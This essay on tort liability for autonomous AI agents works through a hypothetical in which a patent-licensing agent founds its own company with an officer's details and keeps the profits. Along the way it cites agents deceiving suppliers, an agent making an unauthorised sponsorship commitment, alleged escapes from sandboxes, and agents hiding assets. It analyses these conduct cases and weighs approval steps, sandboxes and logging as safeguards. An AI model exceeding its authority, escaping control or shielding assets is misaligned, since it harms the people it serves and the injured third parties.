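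Reviewing every act would cost $200,000, twice as much as it could save even if the reviewers never made a mistake, so Parent is not negligent for skipping it. If 1,000 firms used similar AI agents, the agents would injure about ten people a year, and none of those victims could win a lawsuit by arguing that the firm should have reviewed every act.

Suppose Parent could stop Orphan AI from opening any company or bank account without an employee's approval. Such requests are rare, so the rule would cost only $5,000 a year. It would cut the chance of a serious injury from 1% to 0.4%, because most of the danger comes from businesses that nobody at Parent knows about.

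| Precaution | Yearly cost | Fall in yearly chance of injury | Expected loss avoided | Is it negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every act | $200,000 | 1 percentage point | $100,000 | No |
| Approve new companies and accounts | $5,000 | 0.6 points | $60,000 | Yes |
| Add full review to the approval rule | $200,000 | A further 0.4 points | A further $40,000 | No |

The table uses the fall in probability because a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents. The approval rule would be worth its cost if it prevented just over one injury in twenty, so the result doesn't depend much on the guess of a 0.6-point fall. The result for full review is less certain, because the formula could require it if the chance of injury were above 2% or the loss above $20 million. Diagnostic software in many hospitals could easily do that much damage, but courts judge Parent by what it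 could have estimated beforehand, when it didn't yet know it was in the diagnostics business.

Judges and juries rarely have figures like these and usually weigh the three quantities roughly. The victim's lawyer chooses which missing precaution to complain about, and would sensibly pick the approval rule. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) applies the formula to AI in much the same way. Its examples of precautions include human oversight and a ban on creating certain further AI agents. Such a ban might have stopped Orphan AI from building its second tool.

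*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that AI agents are so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. That argument might justify using AI agents, but it is a weak reason to omit a particular precaution. If Parent had required an employee to approve new companies, it would have kept nearly all the benefits of Orphan AI.

### Ordinary precautions and their limits

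Parent could have given Orphan AI a narrower goal, such as making money only by licensing patents. The main drawback is lost opportunity. Fagan gives the example of a manager ordered to buy materials at a fixed price, who can't take advantage when the price falls. Parent presumably gave a broad order because it wanted ideas it hadn't thought of. It could have kept most of that benefit by telling Orphan AI to ask before starting anything new, provided Orphan AI obeyed.

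A spending limit caps what an AI agent can pay, but it may not stop the agent from promising to pay more. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A limit on his bank card would not have stopped the agent from making the promise. A spending limit would also do little to stop Orphan AI from founding a company, because that usually costs no more than a few hundred dollars. The company's income would then arrive outside Parent's budget.

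Restricting credentials is more effective, because an AI agent can't use a password or document that it can't reach. Orphan AI needed access to a patent database and somewhere to write. It didn't need an officer's Social Security number or permission to rent servers. Parent could also have run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks access to everything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. That takes little work for a tool with one job and much more for one that is supposed to find new ways of making money. Some routes are also hard to close. For example, any program that can run code can create a crypto wallet without anyone's permission.

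Approval steps work badly when there are too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 97% of requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with automatic checks. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't explain why they refused less often after seeing more requests.

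Users of the same tool reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They may often prefer a different approach, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A rule about new companies would require people to make few decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 200,000 acts in the example would include 1,600 irreversible ones, or about six per working day. Very few of those would involve opening a company. The estimate is rough because Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering.

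The permission system also has to recognise which acts matter. Yao points out that programming tools ask for approval at technical boundaries, such as running a command or connecting to a network, but not necessarily before a large financial commitment. Such a system might treat a company registration form like any other web page.

Kolt stresses that monitoring identifies problems without preventing or penalising them, and that relying heavily on people to check AI agents defeats much of the purpose of using them. Monitoring remains imperfect, but checking activity logs can still limit the damage, as the attendant on the barge could have done. An employee who saw Orphan, Inc. mentioned in a weekly summary could have withdrawn the software before a hospital used it on the patient.

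Identity checks by banks and registrars don't depend on how well Parent set up its AI agent. When a company opens an account, the bank already has to identify a person who controls it. If registrars had also contacted the person named on each application, Parent might have learned that Orphan AI was using an officer's details. These checks would inconvenience many honest founders, and a hired nominee could pass them. Fagan's story also assumes the law has changed to allow companies with no human owner or manager, which would weaken the checks because registrars would have nobody to contact. He cites Bayern's point that banks could also let anyone with the right passcode use an account that has no named holder. Such changes would remove checks that protect creators as well as victims.

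### Who can take each precaution most cheaply

| Precaution | Cheapest party | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower goal | Deployer | Knows what work it wants |
| Spending limit | Deployer, through its bank | Sets the budget, which the bank can enforce |
| Restricted credentials | Deployer | Controls the passwords and files |
| Approval of new companies and accounts | Developer and deployer | The developer can build the feature once for all customers, and the deployer knows which requests to approve |
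| Activity logs | Developer or deployer, whichever runs the system | Can record activity automatically |
| Identity checks | Bank and registrar | Already process the applications |

Parent built Orphan AI and put it to work, so it can't easily blame another firm for a missing approval step. If it had rented a complete AI agent, other firms might share the blame. Yao argues that a developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if it lets an AI agent make serious commitments without spending caps, limited permissions or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority may share the fault. But Yao gives little weight to a user's agreement to a single setup prompt once the agent has been working on its own for a long time.

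Because developers are experts, courts may expect more of them. Kolt sees a drawback in holding AI agents built for a specialised field to a higher standard. Wealthy developers might avoid such fields, including medicine, and leave them to smaller firms with less money to spend on safety.

The patient can't always sue the party that can take a precaution most cheaply. American courts generally hold that a bank owes no duty of care to strangers whom its customers injure, and state registrars usually have some immunity from lawsuits. Legislators would probably have to require stricter identity checks directly.

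### What "responsible programming" can achieve

Fagan doesn't explain what responsible programming includes. If it means training the model well and giving it good instructions, he is probably right that it could not have guaranteed control. Training makes good conduct more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as shown by the tests in which AI agents deceived suppliers. Fagan also imagines a directive in Orphan AI's original code to hand over all its profits. If that directive were only an instruction to the model, the model might not follow it.

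Parent could restrict Orphan AI's permissions with an ordinary program that blocks a registration form until an employee enters a code, however Orphan AI interprets its orders. Such a program is also easy to test, because an engineer can try to send the form without the code, whereas there is no comparably simple test of whether a model will be loyal.

Desai and Riedl recommend combining training with limits in software interfaces. They find that current training methods leave out legal duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include them. Such training might have led Orphan AI to recognise that a company which kept its own profits was not serving Parent.

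Permissions block only the routes that somebody thought of. Fagan's "may" is therefore fair for an AI agent with broad access to a firm's systems, but too generous for a patent-search tool, which needed very little access. Parent could probably have prevented the founding of Orphan, Inc. without knowing exactly what Orphan AI would do.

Parent could still be liable even if other firms don't require approval for new companies either. Mukherjee and Chang cite another of Hand's opinions, from 1932, about tugboats that had no radios to receive weather warnings. Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, so following its custom is not a complete defence. Custom can also count against Parent. Anthropic's study of AI agents estimated that 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, so a firm with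 none would be well below common practice. Official standards could make this easier to argue, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that future ones from NIST, the US standards agency, may become accepted practice.

### Proving which precaution was missing

In the barge case, everyone could see that nobody was aboard, but the patient can't see what permissions Orphan AI had or whether anyone read its logs. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents in a process called discovery, but she can use it fully only after she has identified Parent and filed a plausible claim.

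She must then show that the missing precaution was worth the burden and would have prevented her injury. Parent could argue that a busy employee would have approved the new company anyway, and the 97% approval rate would support that argument. Her best answer is that people examine rare and important requests more carefully.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest that an AI system's own records could help a court estimate P and L. If Orphan AI had logged a warning that nobody had properly tested the diagnostic software, Parent would find it hard to claim that the danger was unknowable. But many risk scores would be less useful because they only measure whether text breaks the developer's rules.

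Parent may have kept no logs. Yao argues that missing or selective logs can justify assuming the worst about whoever controlled the logging, or making that party prove it wasn't at fault. Otherwise, a creator could improve its chances in court by recording less. American courts already make that assumption when a party destroys evidence, but they are generally less willing to do so when the party never created the evidence.

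Another proposal, from legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, does not depend on how an AI works internally. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes his test, which treats an AI as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose doctors read 70% of scans and miss 10 tumours in every 100, while other software reads the remaining 30% and misses 6. The weighted average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6, or 8.8. If Orphan, Inc.'s software misses 12, the patient can show that it was unreasonable without examining any code. If it misses 8, she loses, even though nobody at Parent approved the product. The test works well for diagnosis, where there are many doctors and programs to compare. It would be of little use for judging the decision to found a company, because so few AI agents have done it.

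### What negligence law gives the victim

Because an approval rule costs so little, a court would probably find that Parent could have prevented harm from an unapproved business. It would still be harder for the patient to show that Parent should have expected this type of injury. If she can't show that, or if no precaution was worth its cost, she normally gets nothing from Parent for negligence and would need to claim under strict liability instead.

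In the table, "preventable" means that some precaution would have stopped the harm and cost less than the expected loss it avoided.

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The victim can recover damages if she proves which precaution was missing and that it would have prevented her injury. | She gets nothing, unless it was unreasonable to use the AI agent at all. |
| Not foreseeable | She gets nothing, even if a cheap rule would have stopped the harm, because Parent had no reason to guard against it. | She gets nothing. |

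## Holding the creator liable without proof of fault

Fagan writes that "a strict liability standard could be applied" to Parent when nobody could have foreseen or avoided the break in control, but doesn't say which standard. American law has no general rule that makes people pay for harm regardless of fault, only several narrower ones, and the patient would have to fit her case into one of them.

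These rules may work differently before and after Orphan AI founds its company, so this section uses one hypothetical victim from each period. The first is a worker. While Orphan AI is still licensing patents for Parent, it tells a manufacturer that one of Parent's connectors can carry a higher voltage than it can, and the connector overheats and burns the worker. The second is the patient whose tumour Orphan, Inc.'s software missed.

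### The AI agent as a tool

The simplest argument is that Orphan AI is Parent's tool, so whatever it does counts as Parent's act. The worker would have to show that Parent was using Orphan AI when Orphan AI gave the wrong voltage, which is easy because Orphan AI's job was to license patents.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a California bill, describes how Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket for his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. When he claimed it, the airline refused and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

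But the tribunal also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tool argument establishes whose act it was, but not whether the act was wrongful. If the head flies off a carpenter's hammer and hits a passer-by, the carpenter swung the hammer but normally pays only if he was careless. The worker can likewise attribute the wrong voltage to Parent, but he probably still has to show that a reasonable firm would have checked it.

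With contracts, by contrast, a licence that Orphan AI agrees to binds Parent no matter how careful Parent was. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract that no human has read.

The patient has an extra difficulty because Orphan, Inc., a separate legal person, sold the software. She would argue that founding the company was just one more thing Parent's tool did. This argument is good while Orphan AI runs on Parent's servers, on Parent's orders and at Parent's expense. It is much weaker if the copy has moved elsewhere and pays its own bills, because Parent is no longer using that copy in any ordinary sense.

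### The AI agent as an employee

Vicarious liability is strict for the employer. An employer pays for an employee's wrongs even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee perfectly. The victim must still show that the wrongdoer was an employee, committed a tort and was acting within the scope of the job.

Software isn't an employee, and it can't commit a tort because it isn't a person and owes nobody a duty of care. A court would have to extend the rule by analogy and ask whether a human employee who did the same thing would have been at fault. Gervais and Nay (2026) favour a similar approach in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, and think this can serve the practical purposes of legal personhood without making the AI a person.

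The analogy would help both victims considerably, because they would have to prove fault only in what Orphan AI did, not in what Parent's staff did. A human manager who sold diagnostic software without testing it would clearly be careless. The patient would no longer need to identify which precaution Parent had failed to take.

Her problem would be the scope of the job. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite two versions of the test for scope. The current Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct in which the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An older version excludes conduct that is different in kind from the authorised work, far outside its time and place, or too little motivated by a wish to serve the employer. In a 1995 case they cite, California's highest court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an employee's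 sexual assault.

The worker's claim meets either version of the test. The patient's could go either way. Medical software differs in kind from patent licences, and the money went to Orphan, Inc., but Parent had ordered Orphan AI to generate profit, and Orphan AI was arguably carrying out that order. A test based on the employee's purpose is especially hard to apply here, because the court would have to decide whom Orphan AI was trying to serve.

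Fagan accepts in a footnote that opinions may differ if an AI clearly exceeds its authority, for example by ignoring explicit instructions. With human employees, an explicit ban doesn't automatically protect the employer, because courts often treat a forbidden act as part of the job if the employee was doing the employer's work at the time. Treating AI agents the same way would be sensible, because otherwise a firm could escape liability by instructing its agent never to harm anyone.

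### What Ayres and Balkin propose

Fagan cites Ayres and Balkin for strict liability. Their essay does mention it, but is mostly about the problem AI poses for the many legal rules that depend on what a defendant intended or knew. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do, so a firm might avoid liability by having a program make the statement.

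They suggest two ways around this. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or courts could ignore intention and judge the conduct by an external standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. In their view, the best reason for considering a defendant's state of mind is to protect human freedom, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop people from speaking. That reason doesn't apply to software, which has no freedom to protect.

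They argue that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. The standard of care therefore depends on the work. A firm that uses AI to manage other people's money would owe its clients the highest level of care, because a human trustee would. Under this approach, a firm that uses AI would be strictly liable if, and only if, a human doing the same work would already be.

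One sentence in the essay seems to go further. It says that people who use AI should be responsible for harms that occur "when the risks of using the technology are realized". Taken alone, that would make Parent pay for nearly everything. But a few lines later Ayres and Balkin list negligence as one of the standards that might apply, and both of their worked examples rest on reasonable care:

- A language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training data, filters, testing and updates.
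- A model reproduces copyrighted work. A company that had put enough effort into reducing the risk would have a defence, even though its model still copied something.

A 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance would have imposed strict liability for breaches of securities law unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. That standard is closer to negligence with the burden of proof reversed than to strict liability.

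Ayres and Balkin's proposal adds little to the worker's claim, because negligence is already an objective standard. It would help the patient more if Orphan AI had told hospitals that the software had passed trials that never took place, because she could then allege fraud without proving what went on inside a model. But the presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, so Parent could still argue that nobody could have foreseen Orphan, Inc. The proposal gives Fagan a way to hold creators to familiar standards, but no reason to choose strict liability for Parent.

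### Tigers and reservoirs

The law on dangerous animals, such as the rule about tigers, deals with loss of control. English judges applied similar reasoning to water in Rylands v Fletcher (1868). A mill owner's new reservoir burst into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless himself, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

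The closest existing model for what Fagan has in mind is the rule that the owner of a tiger or a reservoir is liable because the animal or the water escaped. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, an employer may avoid liability if the employee went off on an independent project.

Software can escape too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to find out. No court has tested these allegations yet. The fund and three other groups filed the complaint in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want an injunction, so the case is unlikely to decide who should compensate a victim.

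The rule for tigers covers animals that are dangerous as a kind. The owner of a dog or other domestic animal is traditionally strictly liable only after having reason to know that the particular animal is unusually dangerous. An AI agent with a record of deceiving suppliers is rather like a dog that has already bitten someone, at least if the next victim is a supplier. Parent could say that its patent tool had never harmed anyone. A developer with thousands of customers might know of earlier harm caused by its AI.

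Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be a common activity. Courts don't apply this rule to ordinary driving, even though it kills many people, because nearly everyone drives.

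The worker would lose because licensing patents is not physically dangerous. The patient would have a better case if she described the activity narrowly, as giving an AI agent money and credentials and leaving it unsupervised. Even then, she would struggle to show that a patent tool creates a highly significant risk of physical injury.

The rule also requires a foreseeable risk. The patient wouldn't have to prove that Parent was careless, but her claim under this rule would still fail if the danger was unforeseeable. Fagan goes directly from an unforeseeable break to strict liability, as though strict liability solved the foreseeability problem. It largely does for wild animals, because everyone knows that animals such as tigers are dangerous. Nobody has classified AI agents yet, and a legislature could do so more cleanly than a court.

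### Product liability in the United States

Manufacturers and sellers are liable for injuries that defective products cause. If a single item has a manufacturing fault, the victim doesn't have to show carelessness. If the victim claims that the design itself is defective, many courts compare its risks with its usefulness and ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. This test is close to negligence, but the victim can focus on the product and doesn't have to prove what the company's employees knew.

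At least one federal court has treated an AI system as a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old user, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product and let the product liability claims proceed. The company also argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot writes. According to the National Law Review, the court accepted that the company could raise its users' rights but wasn't prepared to hold that the output was speech.

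That ruling decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the company was liable. More rulings should follow. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California in San Francisco issued an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which brings together suits against OpenAI from different counties.

These cases concern chatbots that companies offered to the public. Orphan, Inc. also offered its diagnostic software to the public, so the patient has a good product claim against it. Her claim against Parent is weak because Parent sold neither the diagnostic software nor Orphan AI, which it built for its own use. The worker has a similar problem and would do better to sue whoever made the connector.

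If Parent had bought Orphan AI from a developer, the developer would have sold a product, and both victims could argue that the product was defective. American product liability law therefore applies far more easily to a firm that sells AI agents than to one that builds an agent and keeps it. This difference is hard to justify from the patient's point of view, since the danger to her is the same.

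### The European directive

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, may close part of that gap. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use, so Parent might count as the manufacturer of Orphan AI if it put the tool into service in Europe.

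The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her a kind of harm the directive covers, such as personal injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer was not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That suited products such as toasters, which don't usually change after they leave the factory. The new directive removes this defence for software defects that arise while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for this purpose if it can supply updates, whether or not it does so.

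The directive's idea of control is very different from Fagan's. Under the directive, Parent would keep control after the founding of Orphan, Inc. for as long as it could rewrite the tool on its own servers. It would probably lose control of a copy that moved to servers Parent couldn't access. Even then, the patient could argue that the tendency to leave was a defect that Orphan AI already had.

The directive also makes proof easier for victims. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A creator would therefore gain much less from withholding its records.

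Parent would still have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. Parent could not rely on its own ignorance if someone else could have discovered the defect. The tests and incidents of 2026 would make this defence difficult to argue for AI agents that exceed their instructions.

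The patient's main difficulty would be that two products are involved, the diagnostic software that missed her tumour and Orphan AI, which created that software. To hold Parent liable, she has to show that a defect in Orphan AI caused her injury. If she sues over the diagnostic software alone, the manufacturer is Orphan, Inc. If that company is outside the EU, she can also sue the firm that imported the software.

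### California's AB 316

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot use as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule comes from AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code.

The statute doesn't create strict liability. TechNet, an industry group, warned that it might, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025) that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. The bill removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California. The Senate Judiciary Committee added that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, and said it knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

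The statute expressly preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. It also lets a defendant present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

The part about foreseeability matters most to Parent. According to an earlier analysis that the Assembly committee quoted in May 2025, defendants were likely to argue that an AI had acted unforeseeably, and the bill was meant to rule out that argument. Industry groups complained that the wording might exclude relevant evidence. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), reports that the Senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify which defences and evidence it affected. The enacted version protects the evidence that the earlier analysis seemed to support excluding.

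As a result, Parent can't argue to a California jury that Orphan AI founded the company on its own, though it can argue that no reasonable firm would have expected Orphan AI to do so. The two arguments are so similar that judges will have trouble allowing one while excluding the other.

Another possible loophole is that Parent could ask the jury to assign a share of the fault to Orphan, Inc., the company that its own AI founded. The jury can't assign fault to Orphan AI, which is not a "person or entity", but Orphan, Inc. is an entity. The patient would reply that blaming the company amounts to the banned defence. She might be right, but the wording doesn't settle it.

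Parent might also argue that Orphan AI acted outside its authority. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of "rogue AI" would make this argument, and left the question open. AB 316 probably wouldn't bar it, because a victim who relies on vicarious liability has to prove that the act was within the scope of the job. By disputing that, Parent would be denying part of the victim's case rather than raising a separate defence.

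No reported decision appears to have applied the section yet, though trial courts leave many rulings unpublished. Losing the defence may make little difference to defendants. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a federal case in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. AB 316 would leave both arguments available in California.

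### Why strict liability affects the number of AI agents

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, contributed most to the economic case for strict liability. He pointed out that harm depends on both how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Negligence law controls care well but the amount of activity poorly, because courts can tell whether someone drove carefully but rarely ask whether the trip was worth making.

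In the invented figures from the discussion of precautions, the approval rule for new companies and accounts costs $5,000 a year per AI agent and leaves an expected loss of $40,000. Full review costs too much to be worth adding under either standard, so strict liability makes Parent no more careful than negligence does.

If Parent has adopted the approval rule, it pays nothing under negligence for the injuries that still happen, but under strict liability it pays for all of them. Suppose Parent can run up to four AI agents, and each additional agent earns less because the best opportunities are already taken.

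| AI agent | Yearly earnings | Parent's gain under negligence | Parent's expected gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Second | $60,000 | $55,000 | $15,000 |
| Third | $40,000 | $35,000 | −$5,000 |
| Fourth | $20,000 | $15,000 | −$25,000 |

Parent runs all four agents under negligence but two under strict liability, because the third and fourth are profitable for it only if strangers bear the risk. Four agents earn $220,000, and society gains $40,000 after $20,000 for precautions and $160,000 in expected injuries. Two agents earn $160,000, and society gains $70,000 after $10,000 for precautions and $80,000 in expected injuries.

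The result depends on Parent's earnings being a fair measure of the benefits. If the inventions were also very valuable to other people, strict liability could make Parent run too few agents. Parent also needs some idea of the total risk. It doesn't have to foresee a medical diagnostics company, just as a haulage firm doesn't have to foresee each crash. But if it believes the risk is zero, it will run all four agents anyway.

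### When nobody could have prevented the harm

Arbel and colleagues doubt that strict liability would achieve much. They write that making someone pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented "supplies no deterrence" and may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective".

In Arbel and colleagues' main example, a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant brings in a swarm of AI agents from several companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The user never saw the technical details. Arbel and colleagues also imagine a Wal-Mart employee who murders people. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee all the time, but the employee can easily choose not to kill. They therefore want the law to penalise AI agents as well, by taking money the agents need for their goals.

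They are right that liability can't produce a precaution that doesn't exist, but someone who can't make an AI agent safer can still use fewer agents or none. Ayres and Balkin similarly include people's "choices to use AI in the first place" among the risks that regulation should address. The objection is much stronger for the home user, who can't estimate the danger and gains only faster internet. Parent runs AI agents for profit and can weigh the expected cost of accidents against what the agents earn.

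Arbel and colleagues prefer to start with the ordinary protections that company owners have, but they would give vicarious liability "more teeth" if experience showed a need for it.

Compensation is a separate reason to make Parent pay. Without strict liability, the patient bears the loss from an injury that nobody could have prevented. Parent chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it, whereas she had no say. Health insurance or a public fund could compensate her more cheaply than a lawsuit, but then the cost of the accident would no longer affect how many AI agents Parent runs, unless creators paid for the fund.

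Parent could buy insurance, which would remove much of the unfairness of one firm facing a rare and ruinous bill. If 1,000 firms with the approval rule each had a 0.4% chance of causing a $10 million injury, insurers would expect four injuries and $40 million in claims a year. Each firm would pay $40,000 plus the insurer's costs. A firm without the rule has a 1% chance of causing an injury, so its premium would be at least $100,000. The $60,000 difference would give even a manager who has never thought about AI agents founding companies a strong reason to spend $5,000 on the rule.

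This works less well if the accidents happen together. If 200 of those firms rent the same model and a faulty update causes an injury at each, the claims would total $2 billion, fifty times what the insurers expected for the whole year. Insurers also have little data for estimating a figure like 0.4%, so early premiums would involve a lot of guesswork.

### Dividing the cost between developer and deployer

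So far Parent has both developed and deployed the AI. When different companies do these jobs, Ayres and Balkin would give each a duty that fits its role, as with companies that contribute to an ordinary product. For example, the developer would be responsible for training and testing, and the deployer for making the service reasonably safe in ordinary use.

The patient would prefer joint and several liability, which lets her collect her full damages from any one of them and leaves them to argue over their shares. The Assembly committee notes that this already applies to strict product liability and could extend to AI if courts treat it as a product. The European directive has a similar rule. Joint and several liability protects her if the deployer is insolvent, but a wealthy developer might have to pay for orders it never saw.

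Splitting damages equally can weaken both parties' incentives to take precautions. Suppose the deployer could eliminate the remaining $40,000 expected loss by paying a specialist $30,000 a year to check every new line of business. The check is worth making, but if the developer pays half of any damages, the deployer saves only $20,000 by making it and will probably not bother. The shares should therefore depend on who failed to take a worthwhile precaution, even if the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. AB 316 leaves room for this by allowing evidence of other parties' fault.

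When nobody has left out a worthwhile precaution, there is a good case for making the deployer bear most of the cost, because it decides how many AI agents to run and what to tell them, and it takes the profits. The developer should pay for harm caused by faults in the model, or by its failure to tell customers about test results that showed a danger. The two can also shift the cost by contract. A developer that expects to pay damages will charge more, and might offer a discount to deployers that require approval before an agent forms a company, but if it can't tell careful customers from careless ones, the careful ones will pay too much.

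A developer that gives its model away cannot raise its price to cover liability and often does not know who is using it. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product takes on the liability instead.

An untraceable copy of Orphan AI is the hardest case. The patient may be able to identify the underlying model, and so its developer, without learning that Parent existed. If the law made the developer pay in full, the patient would be compensated. But the developer would be paying for harm caused by Parent's order, and Parent would have no reason to give better orders in future.

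## Making the company pay from its own assets

The patient has a good product liability claim against Orphan, Inc., whose software missed her tumour, but winning helps her only if the company can pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company pays damages out of its own assets, and limited liability normally protects its owners from paying the rest. If the company causes a loss L and has assets A, its victims can collect at most

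min(L, A)

which means the smaller of the two. A company is judgment-proof when A is much smaller than L. Its victims go largely unpaid, and it also has less reason to be careful, because other people will bear most of the loss.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Orphan, Inc.'s software has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million injury, and that proper testing would remove the danger for $50,000 a year. Without testing, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, so the testing is worth doing. But a company that considers only its own finances compares the cost of testing with the damages it expects to pay, which are 1% of min(L, A), the smaller of the loss and the company's assets.

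| Orphan, Inc.'s assets | Patient collects | Patient's unpaid loss | Damages the company expects to pay each year | Does testing save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $10 million | None | $100,000 | Yes |
| $2 million | $2 million | $8 million | $20,000 | No |
| $500,000, after paying out $1.5 million in profits | $500,000 | $9.5 million | $5,000 | No |
| $50,000, after also moving $450,000 to a second company | $50,000 | $9.95 million | $500 | No |

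Testing saves the company money only if it has more than $5 million, because 1% of $5 million is the $50,000 that testing costs. Strict liability doesn't change this, because even if it makes the company owe the patient $10 million, the company can't pay more than it has.

A business can also split itself into two companies from the start. The first owns the algorithm and charges the second a high licence fee. The second sells the software to hospitals and pays nearly all its revenue to the first in fees, so the company that patients can sue never has much money.

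Insurance would solve the problem, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. An insurer would charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the whole risk, but a company with $2 million would save only $20,000 a year in expected damages. It would probably buy a policy only if the law or its customers required one. Hospitals might well do so, since patients could sue them too.

American law lets creditors undo some transfers that put a company's assets out of their reach. Arbel and colleagues cite the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model statute under which a court can reverse a transfer the company made to cheat its creditors. A court can also reverse a transfer that left the company with too little money for its business, if the company got too little in return. The second ground suits AI-run companies better because it doesn't depend on what anyone intended. But creditors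 in most states have about four years to act, and a patient may not discover a missed tumour in time. A court order also can't recover money from a wallet if only the AI agent has the key.

The AI agent could move the business as well as the money. According to LoPucki, forming a new company can cost as little as $70 and take as little as an hour. An AI agent could copy itself into a company abroad and dissolve the original company, which may put the agent beyond the first country's legal reach. A human owner would have to move abroad in person to escape the same way.

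### Looking behind the company

If the company can't pay, the patient can try veil piercing, which makes the company's owners pay. Arbel and colleagues list three situations in which American courts may allow this: the owners gave the company too little capital, mixed its money with their own, or used the company to hide a fraud.

Courts often will not hold an owner personally liable just because the company had too little capital. In Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966), a New York taxi ran a man over. The company that owned it had two cabs and insured each for only the legal minimum of $10,000. The victim claimed that the company's owner, Carlton, had divided his fleet among ten such companies. New York's highest court rejected the claim against Carlton personally as written, because the victim had not alleged that Carlton was really running the business as his own. The court distinguished this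 from a claim that the ten companies were really a single business, which could have let the victim collect from all ten companies but not from Carlton.

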